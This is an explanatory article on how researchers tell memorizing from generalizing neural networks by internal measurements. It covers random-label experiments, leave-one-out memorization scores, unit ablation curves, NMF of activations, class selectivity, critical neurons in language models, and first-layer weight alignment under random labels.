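# Internal signatures separating memorizing from generalizing neural networks

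## What does it mean for a network to memorize, and why look inside it?

Internal signatures of memorization are measurable properties of a trained neural network's activations or weights. They differ between networks that have learned a general rule and networks that have stored the answers to their training examples. Both kinds of network can fit their training data perfectly. Most research on the subject uses image classifiers, because it is easy to make them memorize by replacing the correct labels with random ones and training as usual.

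### Networks, training and testing

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. In an image classifier, the input is a list of pixel values and the output is a score for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". The network predicts the class with the highest score. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, usually the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's activation for that image. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so its activation is a grid of numbers, called a channel or feature map. The whole channel counts as one unit.

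Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to lower the training loss, a number that is small when the network gives high scores to the labels in the training set. The standard procedure, stochastic gradient descent, calculates how the loss on a small batch of examples would change with each weight, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. Training accuracy is the share of training examples for which the network predicts the given label. Test accuracy is the same share on examples outside the training set, and the generalization gap is the difference between the two.

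Several of the proposed signatures rest on one more piece of mathematics, and two dimensions are enough to show it. Record the activations of two units for thousands of images and plot each image as a point. Suppose each unit's activation has variance 5, and the two tend to rise and fall together, with covariance 4. (Covariance is the average product of the two units' deviations from their means.) The points then form a cigar-shaped cloud along the diagonal. The covariance matrix holds all these numbers:

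$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretch factor. This matrix has two such directions, (1, 1) along the cigar with eigenvalue 9 and (1, −1) across it with eigenvalue 1. The eigenvalues are the variances of the cloud along those directions, so the long axis accounts for 90% of the total variance. These perpendicular axes are called the principal components. The same calculation works with thousands of units, and it also works on weights if we treat each unit's incoming weights as one point.

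### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on the original data and on a copy in which every label was replaced with a randomly drawn class. The random labels stayed fixed from epoch to epoch, so a network could in principle fit them, but nothing about a picture predicted its label. They kept the architecture, optimizer and learning-rate settings the same. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They also used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracies in percent for networks trained without any explicit measure against overfitting.

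| Network and dataset | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three fully connected layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

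Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. Even with two of the usual remedies against overfitting, dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the ImageNet network fitted 91.18% of its random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network needs surprisingly few weights to do this. A two-layer ReLU network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels to *n* distinct inputs of *d* numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two land on the same spot, and gives each of *n* hidden units a threshold just below a different point. The lowest point then activates one unit, the next point two, and so on. The construction sets the output weights in the same order, so that each new weight corrects the next label without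 changing the earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colors, this takes 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

A network built that way is a lookup table, but we cannot tell from training accuracy whether gradient descent finds anything like it. The two Inception networks in the top row share their architecture, number of weights, images and training procedure. Any quantity that depends only on those things is the same for both, so it cannot explain a gap of 76 percentage points in test accuracy. This rules out explanations based on classical measures of capacity such as the VC dimension, which describe what a family of networks could fit. The two networks differ in their labels and, as a result, in their learned weights. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows that simple linear models, too,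 can fit noisy labels perfectly and still generalize reasonably well.

Test accuracy can tell the two networks apart at the extremes in the table, but it requires labeled data that the network has not seen, and it gives one number for the whole network. Many cases are also mixed. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only part of the labels, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Such a network has learned something general and has also stored exceptions. Test accuracy does not show which examples the network stored or where it stored them.

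Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks from different starting weights on the same random labels for CIFAR-10. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they disagreed more and more with one another even as they grew more confident. Networks trained on true labels showed little disagreement on either set. A signature of memorization would therefore have to be something that many quite different solutions have in common, since there is no single "memorizing function" to look for.

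### Two tests for memorization

"Memorization" has no settled meaning. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list seven definitions in *Memorization in deep learning* and complain that many papers use the word for any kind of learning or fitting. A narrower sense is more useful here: a network memorizes an example if it gives the training label only because that example, with that label, was in the training set.

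A simpler way to test for this is to plant mislabeled examples. If a photograph of a horse is labeled "ship", nothing in the other 49,999 pictures supports that label. If the trained network still predicts "ship" for that photograph, it has almost certainly memorized the example. The test takes little compute and works on a single network, but it requires altering the data and covers only the altered examples.

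For ordinary examples there is the leave-one-out score, which Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, introduced as a formal definition of label memorization:

$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here *A* is the training procedure, *S* is the training set, and *S* with the superscript is the same set without example *i*, which has input *x* and label *y*. The letter *h* stands for a trained network, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. Suppose 98 of 100 networks trained with an odd photograph of a bee label it "bee", but only 13 of 100 trained without it do. The score is 0.98 − 0.13 = 0.85. For an ordinary close-up of a bee, the counts might be 100 and 99, giving a score of 0.01. The mislabeled horse would score close to 1.

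Feldman suggests calling a label memorized when its memorization score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. He also notes that the average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the generalization gap. For the small Inception network, that average is roughly 0.90 with random labels and 0.14 with true ones, so the network that generalizes also memorizes, but much less.

Memorization is not necessarily a defect. Feldman argues that natural data contain many rare subgroups, some of which appear only once in the training set. A learner cannot tell from one example whether it represents a subgroup that will appear again or is a useless outlier. Ignoring all such examples reduces accuracy, so the best policy is to memorize them all, including the outliers.

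Measuring the score directly would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated it with far fewer. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits), giving every network a random 70% of the data. Each example was therefore missing for about 30% of the networks, so the same networks could be used to score every example. About 32% of ImageNet examples scored 0.3 or more. The high-scoring examples were a mix of atypical pictures and outright mistakes, and removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for an equally large random set. On CIFAR-100, largely the same examples scored high across different architectures of similar accuracy.

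Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, object that the leave-one-out score really measures generalization, since it tests whether the rest of the data suffices to predict an example. Two near-identical pictures both score low, even if the network has stored them, because each makes the other predictable. The researchers instead add an output layer that uses the network's last hidden activations to predict a random tag assigned to each training image. This layer recovered about 70% of the tags for an ImageNet network trained only on correct labels, but failed for an untrained network. Per-example results barely correlated with the leave-one-out score on CIFAR-100 (r = 0.08). The objection about duplicates is sound, but the tags show whether the activations keep individual images distinguishable, not whether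 the network needed to train on an image to label it correctly.

*Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines the consistency score, or C-score, which is closely related to the leave-one-out score. It is the probability that a network predicts an example's label correctly without having trained on that example, averaged over training sets containing 10% to 90% of the data. At a fixed training-set size, it is the second term of the formula above. Modern networks fit nearly every training example, so the first term is close to 1, and one minus the C-score approximates the memorization score. For the odd bee, this gives 0.87 instead of 0.85. Jiang and colleagues published their scores, so later researchers could pick out likely memorized examples without training thousands of networks themselves.

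### Simple patterns first, noise later

Some of the difference between learning a rule and storing answers can be seen during training, without looking inside the network. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the labels randomized. Accuracy on held-out images with true labels peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. During that decline, changes in pixel values too small to notice could flip the predicted class for a growing share of images.

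Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured the two phases. They gave 40% of MNIST training images a wrong label. After 5 epochs, a small fully connected network predicted the true label for 95.7% of the mislabeled images. After 200 epochs, it predicted the wrong training label for 98% of them, and test accuracy had dropped from a peak of 96.5% to 65.9%.

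Networks don't always learn the correct labels before the wrong ones, and the order depends partly on how they are trained. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and computed every update from the full training set instead of small batches. Accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly earlier than accuracy on the correct ones, and the same happened with a three-layer network on MNIST. Their explanation is that each wrong label can pull harder on the weights at the start of training.

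### Requirements for an internal signature

A useful signature has to separate networks that have the same training accuracy, since otherwise it may only detect that one of them has not finished training. But random labels take longer to fit, so networks matched on accuracy will have trained for different lengths of time. In the experiments of Attri and Guth, the number of passes through the data needed for 95% training accuracy leveled off at about 10 for true labels and 35 for random ones as the dataset grew. Any property that grows with the number of updates will then look like a mark of memorization.

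For this reason, a signature should survive changes in training length and architecture. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) describes one that depends heavily on timing. It concerns the directions in which individual examples push the last layer's weights, known as their gradients. While a network is fitting wrong labels, these gradients spread over more directions, and once it has fitted them the spread collapses. Someone who inspected only the finished network could miss it. The overall size of the weights is an even less reliable guide. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with two linear models that differed only in image preprocessing, and the one with the larger weights (a norm of 390 against 220) made half as many test errors.

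The last requirement is the hardest to meet with the usual experiments. Random labels force a network to memorize, but they also put conflicting labels on similar pictures, and a measurement may reflect only that conflict. A signature of memorization itself should also appear for correctly labeled but unusual examples, such as the odd bee pictures with high leave-one-out scores.

Signatures also differ in what they describe. Some give one number for a whole network, such as how quickly its accuracy falls as an experimenter silences single units. Comparing a group of memorizing networks with a group of generalizing ones is enough to test these. Other signatures locate memorization in particular layers, as in the disputed claim that it happens in the last ones. Supporting such a claim requires changing or replacing those layers and seeing what the network loses. The most demanding kind links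 a single memorized example, such as one photograph, to particular neurons or weights. Removing them should erase that photograph's label and leave nearly everything else intact.

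## Do memorizing networks depend more on single units?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, silenced the units of trained networks one after another and measured how quickly training accuracy fell. Accuracy fell sooner in networks trained on random labels than in networks trained on true labels. Several later papers tried to explain, limit or correct this finding, and it now holds in a narrower form.

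Morcos and colleagues started from an argument about description length, the amount of information it takes to write down what a network has learned. A rule for telling ships from trucks takes the same space whether it covers a thousand pictures or a million. Random labels follow no rule, so each one has to be stored separately. With ten classes, each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take about 166,000 bits. A network that stores them should use more of its capacity than one that has found a rule, and therefore more of the directions in its activations. Disturbing a random direction should then be more likely to affect something the memorizing network needs.

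They call this a rough intuition, and it holds only if the memorizing network uses a sizable part of its capacity. If a network is wide enough to store all its labels in a small part of itself, random damage would mostly miss that part.

### The cumulative ablation curve

Morcos and colleagues use "single direction" to mean the activation of one unit or of a linear combination of units. Their main experiment removes single units in random order. At each step, the experimenter clamps one more unit's activation to zero for every image, leaves the weights unchanged, and measures accuracy on the training set, continuing until no units are left. In a convolutional network, each step zeroes a whole channel. Because the results may depend on the order, they averaged over ten random orders.

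They used training accuracy because a network with fully random labels has no test accuracy to lose. All the curves therefore begin near 100%. They also all end at chance, because a network whose units are silent gives every image the same answer. Any difference lies in between, and the area under the curve summarizes it. Here are two invented networks with ten classes:

| Share of units ablated | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
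|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, training accuracy | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.675 |
| Network B, training accuracy | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

The area is the sum of four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of its two ends. For network A this gives

$$0.25 \times \left(\frac{1.00 + 0.10}{2} + 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.40\right) = 0.675.$$

Network B has the same training accuracy as A when intact, but it relies more on each of its units.

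The effect of clamping a unit also depends on the value the experimenter chooses. Morcos and colleagues found that clamping to zero did less harm in their CIFAR-10 networks than clamping to the unit's average activation, even though the average is closer to what the next layer usually receives, and they used zero throughout. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found a few cases in fully connected networks where the average did less harm. Curves from different papers are comparable only if the clamping value is the same.

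### Random labels and random damage

Morcos and colleagues tested a fully connected network with two hidden layers on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. (A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train.) They shuffled the labels among a chosen fraction of the images, which kept the number of images in each class the same.

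In all three designs, networks trained on shuffled labels lost training accuracy after fewer ablations than networks trained on true labels, though a larger fraction of shuffled labels did not always mean an earlier loss. The experimenters ablated units in every hidden layer on MNIST, but only channels in the last three layers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the result for these larger networks applies only to late layers. The experiments also measured average accuracy over the whole training set, so they don't show how few units must be ablated to change the prediction for one memorized example.

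Silencing units tests only the directions in activation space that line up with individual units. A network might withstand the loss of any one unit and still depend on a particular combination of units. To test other directions, Morcos and colleagues added independent random noise to all units at once, which pushes the activations in a random direction. They scaled the noise to each unit's normal variation and increased it step by step. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two datasets they used for this test, networks trained on random labels again lost accuracy at lower noise levels than networks trained on true labels.

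The comparison does not control for how long the networks trained after fitting their labels. All the CIFAR-10 networks trained for 100 epochs, but random labels take longer to fit, so the networks trained on them had fewer epochs left to raise the score of the given label further above the others. Accuracy does not measure this margin, but a prediction with a smaller margin is easier to change. Part of the fragility may therefore come from smaller margins, which more training might widen.

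### Correct labels, different test accuracy

A network trained on random labels can only memorize, so Morcos and colleagues also tested whether the pattern holds among networks that all learn from correct labels but differ in how well they generalize. They trained 200 networks of the same design on unmodified CIFAR-10, varying the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate (the size of each training step). The five networks with the smallest generalization error withstood ablation better than the five with the largest. The 200 networks fell into distinct clusters, as if reliance on single units jumped between levels. Within clusters, too, networks with a larger area under the ablation curve tended to have a smaller generalization error.

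They then tried using the area to choose training settings without a test set. They trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10, two for each of 96 combinations of settings. The Spearman correlation between area and test accuracy, which is 1 when the two rankings match exactly, was 0.914. When they drew 48 of the 96 combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area, it had the best test accuracy of the 48 in 13% of draws and was among the top five in 83%. On average, its test accuracy was about one percentage point below that of the best available choice.

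The area also changed during training. In an MNIST network, it began to fall at about the point where training loss and test loss diverged, which is when one would want to stop training. Morcos and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of −0.728 between area and test loss, but it is unclear for which network. In the text, this value belongs to the MNIST experiment, while the figure caption names a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

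Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, found a weaker version of the same relationship. They trained 96 CIFAR-10 networks with different batch sizes, optimizers and amounts of weight decay, and ablated channels at random in the last three convolutional layers. The area's Pearson correlation with generalization error, a measure of how closely the two follow a straight line, was −0.61. The gap between this number and the 0.914 doesn't have a single explanation, because they are different statistics from different sets of networks, but it suggests that the strength of the relationship depends on which settings the experimenter varies.

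### Learning rate and batch normalization as common causes

The learning rate is an obvious possible confounder in the 200-network experiment. Morcos and colleagues varied it to produce networks that generalize to different degrees. If it also affects how widely a network spreads information over its units, robustness and test accuracy will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Morcos and colleagues do not report the correlation among networks that share a learning rate.

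The 192 networks differed in learning rate and batch size, and here there is a specific mechanism to worry about. The convolutional networks used batch normalization, a standard technique that rescales each unit's input *h* during training:

$$\hat{h} = \gamma\,\frac{h - \mu_B}{\sigma_B} + \beta$$

The mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* come from the current batch of training examples, and the network learns the scale *γ* and shift *β*. An image's normalized values therefore depend slightly on which other images are in its batch. For a batch of *M* images, the batch mean differs from the overall mean by about 1/√*M* standard deviations, which is 0.18 for a batch of 32 and 0.04 for a batch of 512.

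Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization*, worked out what this noise does in a one-layer network. On average, it has nearly the same effect as using fixed means and standard deviations and adding a penalty *ζγ²* to the loss, where

$$\zeta = \frac{\rho + 2}{8M}\,I(\gamma) + \frac{1}{2M}\,\overline{s(\bar h)}.$$

Here *ρ* describes how heavy the tails of the unit's input distribution are, and *I*(*γ*) is the average squared slope of the loss with respect to *γ*. The last factor is the unit's normalized input, squashed to between 0 and 1 and averaged over the training set. It is larger for units with larger outputs, so the penalty pushes units toward outputs of similar size, and damage to any one unit then does less harm. Both terms are inversely proportional to the batch size, so by this analysis smaller batches make a network less reliant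 on single units and improve its test accuracy. Batch normalization also lets training use higher learning rates, so its direct effect is hard to separate from the effect of those rates.

A sweep over batch sizes is weak evidence that memorizing makes a network rely on single units, because a common cause could produce both. This matters little to someone who only wants to rank training settings, since a predictor can work for that even if the correlation comes from a common cause. That person might still prefer a predictor that uses only the weights and needs no training images.

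Morcos and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without batch normalization, and the networks with it were far more robust to ablation. This could mean that batch normalization improves generalization by spreading information over more units, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that training methods can reduce reliance on single units without improving generalization. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional design, to recognize 365 kinds of scene. Adding batch normalization left test accuracy about the same, but removing a single unit did less harm to the class it harmed most. Randomly dropping half the channels of the fifth convolutional layer during training reduced that harm much further, while test accuracy fell by 2%. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on new images, class by class, so their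 results are not a direct test of the area under the training curve.

### Dropout and redundant copies

Dropout silences random units during training, which discourages a network from relying on any single unit. Morcos and colleagues argued that this should work only up to a point, because a memorizing network can preserve a stored label by copying it across several units, and training encourages only as many copies as the dropout rate requires.

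Suppose a stored item sits in three units, any one of which is enough to recall it. If an experimenter silences 20% of all units at random, the chance of losing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If 60% are silenced, the chance is 22%, and at 80% it is 51%. Three copies give nearly complete protection at the damage levels seen in training, but much less at far higher levels.

Morcos and colleagues confirmed this by training MNIST networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, on either true or fully random labels. Both groups kept almost all their training accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster. The networks trained on true labels were about equally robust at every dropout rate, so their robustness did not come from dropout. When a network has been trained with dropout,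 ablation is therefore informative about memorization mainly after the share of ablated units exceeds the dropout rate.

Redundancy can also give networks that compute the same function different ablation curves. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) replace a unit with activation *u* and outgoing weight 1 with two identical units whose outgoing weights are 5 and −4. The sum is still *u* for every input, so the network makes the same predictions and generalizes equally well. But silencing one of the two units changes the sum to 5*u* or −4*u*, which may badly distort the output.

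Training does produce such arrangements to some extent. Casper and colleagues trained AlexNets of several widths on CIFAR-10, silenced random units, and counted how many test images kept their predicted class. Wider networks were much more robust than narrow ones with one variance of the starting weights, but the gain was far smaller with another. Test accuracy held up as the networks got wider in both cases. Networks trained on random labels also developed redundant units, whose activations are weighted sums of other units' activations. Each doubling of the width more than doubled the number of these units. Redundant units therefore don't prove that a network has found a general rule.

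### Random directions and important directions

The most serious challenge comes from Collins and colleagues, who removed chosen directions as well as removing units at random. Removing random units did more damage to the networks trained on random labels, as before. But removing the directions that carried most of a layer's activity did the most damage to the networks without induced memorization. They present this as contrary to the interpretation of Morcos and colleagues, whose definition of a single direction does include combinations of units.

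They found the important directions in two ways. One was to take the principal components of the activations. The other was non-negative matrix factorization, or NMF. Write the activations of a layer as a table *A*, with one row per image and one column per unit. Since a ReLU never gives a negative output, every entry is zero or positive. NMF looks for two smaller tables, also without negative entries, whose product comes as close as possible to *A*:

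$$A \approx U V, \qquad U \text{ is } n \times k, \quad V \text{ is } k \times q$$

Each of the *k* rows of *V* is a pattern of activity over the *q* units, and *U* gives the amount of each pattern in each of the *n* images. Patterns can only add up, not cancel. If all the images in a batch switch on the same units, the layer applies the same linear map to them and a few patterns may be enough, but many more are needed if every image switches on its own set of units.

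Their main experiment reversed ablation. They replaced a layer's activations with the approximation *UV*, gradually increased *k*, and measured how soon accuracy recovered. For each CIFAR-10 class, they used a batch of 50 images with the same label. Networks trained on a larger share of random labels needed more patterns in the deep layers. In an 11-layer network, partly random labels made no difference in the early layers, a large difference in several later ones, and a smaller one in the final convolutional layer, where images with the same label clustered together. With fully random labels, these changes all occurred in earlier layers.

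This is partly a result of the labels themselves, since images that share a random label are unrelated and would not be expected to activate the same units. The results with correct labels are stronger evidence. Among the 96 networks mentioned above, the NMF measure had a correlation of −0.82 with generalization error, compared with −0.61 for random ablation. Collins and colleagues also compared 50 ImageNet classes within one trained network, VGG-19. Classes that needed fewer patterns had higher test accuracy (r = 0.78). Learning rate and batch size cannot explain a difference between classes in the same network, but visually uniform classes may both need fewer patterns and be easier to classify.

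The ablation test passed only the approximation's residual, *A* − *UV*, to the next layer, which removed the *k* strongest patterns and kept the rest. Networks trained on true labels lost the most accuracy in every dataset shown, and the same happened with principal components.

Both results can hold at once because they involve different kinds of damage. In the two-unit cloud from the introduction, each unit had variance 5, and the cloud had variance 9 along its long axis and 1 along its short axis. If we silence the second unit, we can still estimate an image's position along the long axis almost exactly from the first unit's activation (the correlation is 0.95). That activation is only weakly correlated with the image's position along the short axis (0.32). Noise also obscures the short axis more. If we add independent noise of variance 5 to each unit, the noise has variance 5 in every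 direction, which is about half the natural variance along the long axis and five times the natural variance along the short one.

A network that keeps its class information on the long axis will therefore withstand the loss of a unit or a moderate amount of noise, but not the loss of that axis. If a network also needs the short axis to tell individual images apart, random damage destroys these fine distinctions, while removing the long axis leaves some of them intact. The contrast is sharper with hundreds of units, because a random direction in 512 dimensions has on average only 1/512 of its squared length along any given axis.

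This explanation goes beyond what either group measured, but it agrees with the description-length argument. A rule that takes little space may occupy few directions, so random damage rarely hits them, but damage aimed at them does severe harm. Memorizing networks thus rely more than generalizing ones on a typical single direction, but not on their most important directions.

### Why selective units were not more important

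If a generalizing network can lose most single units without harm, that seems to include units with an obvious job, such as one that responds only to trucks. Morcos and colleagues tested this with a class selectivity index borrowed from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

The first mean is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and the second is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 2.0 for trucks and 0.5 for everything else scores (2.0 − 0.5)/(2.0 + 0.5) = 0.6. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

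A unit's selectivity index hardly predicted how much the test loss would rise without that unit. The Spearman correlation was 0.095 in the MNIST network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where the more selective channels tended to matter less. Batch normalization reduced selectivity, even though it increased the information each channel's activation carried about the class. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying networks through such units may be misleading.

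Zhou and colleagues showed that averaging over classes hides much of what a unit does. When they removed a channel that responded to beds from a scene-recognition network, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. The network had 365 classes, so large losses in a few barely changed the average. For more than half of the channels in the same layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and the more selective the channel, the larger the drop in the worst-affected class. Removing random combinations of channels did less harm to individual classes, so the specialization is in the individual channels.

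Comparing units across layers causes another problem, because selectivity rises toward the output while removing a unit tends to do more damage near the input. Suppose two first-layer units have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points. Two second-layer units have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer the more selective unit matters more, but across all four the more selective units seem to matter less. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and Amjad and colleagues found it in fully connected networks. When they removed units one layer at a time, starting with the most selective, accuracy generally fell faster than with random removal.

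That does not settle the question for convolutional networks. Morcos and colleagues looked at layers separately and found a negative relationship in the early layers and none in the later ones. Their convolutional networks used batch normalization, and Amjad and colleagues found the relationship much less clear when they added batch normalization to their own networks. The two groups also removed units differently. Removing one unit at a time can miss an important property that several units share. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes pairs of units where removing both did more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each alone.

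A layer can have many idle and redundant units. In one 250-unit hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, Amjad and colleagues found only about 70 active units. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify, while removing the other 180 had almost no effect. Random ablation would make such a layer look robust mainly because most of its units do nothing.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added the average selectivity index to the training loss so that they could raise or lower selectivity. They avoided ablation because it can only show how removing a unit affects a network that learned to work with it, not whether the network needed to develop selective units. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity to about two-fifths of its usual level without any loss of test accuracy, and to about a twentieth with a loss of about 2%. On Tiny ImageNet,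 a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity improved test accuracy by over 2%. Raising selectivity above its usual level reduced accuracy in every network they tried.

Selective units thus help networks that have them recognize particular classes, but networks with far fewer can generalize equally well. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that removing these units does more damage in the first epochs than later. Selectivity is a poor indicator of memorization because a training setting can lower a network's average selectivity, and a selective unit may respond to a general feature such as a bed.

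### Later work, including transformers

Few studies have used newer kinds of network to repeat the original comparison between networks trained on true and random labels to the same training accuracy. Salah and Yevick (2025) come close in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*. Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. They trained a small network, with 256 hidden units, to add numbers modulo 53 and silenced random units at different stages of training. After about 1,000 epochs, when test accuracy had started to rise, silencing even a few units affected it. After about 1,500 epochs, silencing up to 20% of the units made almost no difference, and serious losses began only at around 50%. These results show the general solution becoming more robust as it matures. They cannot show whether the earlier memorized solution was more fragile, because the plots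 are of test accuracy, which is close to zero during the memorizing phase regardless of how many units are silenced.

Work on transformers, the design behind most language models, has mainly looked for critical neurons. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, examined 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They ranked neurons by how strongly their activations changed when noise disturbed the input, then silenced them, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model collapsed. This took between 3 and 45 neurons. They measured the damage in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, silencing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 10 to over 22,000. Silencing up to 1,000 random neurons in models of about that size raised perplexity only gradually.

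The critical neurons worked as a group, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed them. In a Llama model with one billion weights, perplexity started at 17.9 and stayed below 25 when any three of the four critical neurons were removed. Removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million.

These models clearly generalize, and like the image classifiers Collins and colleagues studied, they tolerate random damage but are extremely sensitive to the loss of a few well-chosen units. This sensitivity varies by model. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), removing five neurons was enough to disable LLaVA-1.5-7b, which answers questions about images, but InstructBLIP, a model of similar size and purpose, kept working when fewer than 1,200 were removed. Neither study compared a memorizing model with a generalizing one, so a transformer's sensitivity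 to a handful of critical neurons is not yet evidence that it has memorized anything.

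## What do the weights learn when the labels are random?

Random labels give a network no rule to learn, but the images still have structure. Neighboring pixels tend to have similar colors, for example, so small patches of an image vary much more in some directions than in others. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) showed that a network's weights adapt to this structure as it memorizes the labels. The first layer's weights have the same principal components as the image patches, and a network that has memorized one set of random labels often learns its next task faster than a new network.

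### The alignment proposition

Let *w* be the incoming weights of a first-layer unit and *x* its input, which in a convolutional layer is a small patch of the image. A 3-by-3 patch in three colors consists of 27 numbers, so each patch and each unit's weights are points in 27 dimensions. Let Σₓ be the covariance matrix of the patches and Σ_w that of the weights. The weights are aligned with the data if the principal components of the data are also principal components of the weights. The variances along these components may differ, and the weights need not vary most in the direction where the patches vary most.

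Maennel and colleagues proved that the first layer is exactly aligned after any number of training steps on random labels, under four conditions:

- The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. In a convolutional layer, the patches also have to be independent of one another and must not overlap.
- The starting weights are isotropic, meaning that their distribution looks the same after any rotation.
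- The labels are independent of the inputs.
- Σ_w is an average over training runs with different starting weights, inputs and labels. A single run is enough only if the layer is infinitely wide.

The number of classes, the learning rate and the design of the later layers make no difference.

The proof uses a symmetry argument, which we can illustrate in two dimensions. If the inputs have two uncorrelated coordinates, *x*₁ with variance 4 and *x*₂ with variance 1, the principal components of the data are the coordinate axes. Any training run has a mirror image, in which *x*₂ has the opposite sign in every input and *w*₂ starts with the opposite sign in every first-layer unit. The mirrored run is exactly as likely as the original, because the flip doesn't change the distribution of the inputs or of the isotropic starting weights, and the labels are independent of both.

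The two runs also remain mirror images during training. Suppose a unit has weights (0.3, 0.5) and the input is (2, 1). The weighted sum is 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1. In the mirrored run, the weights are (0.3, −0.5) and the input is (2, −1), so the sum is 0.3 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1), which is also 1.1. The later layers receive the same number in both runs, so the predictions and the loss are the same. Gradient descent then adds the same multiple of each run's input to that run's weights. If the multiple is −0.1, the weights become (0.1, 0.4) in the original run and (0.1, −0.4) in the mirrored one.

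At the end of training, the product *w*₁*w*₂ therefore has the same size but the opposite sign in the mirrored run. Since the two runs are equally likely, the average satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[w_1 w_2] = -\mathbb{E}[w_1 w_2] = 0.$$

Flipping both coordinates shows in the same way that the average weights are zero, so this product is the covariance. Σ_w is therefore diagonal, and its principal components, like those of the data, are the coordinate axes. The full proof applies the same reasoning to every flip and rotation that leaves the input distribution unchanged.

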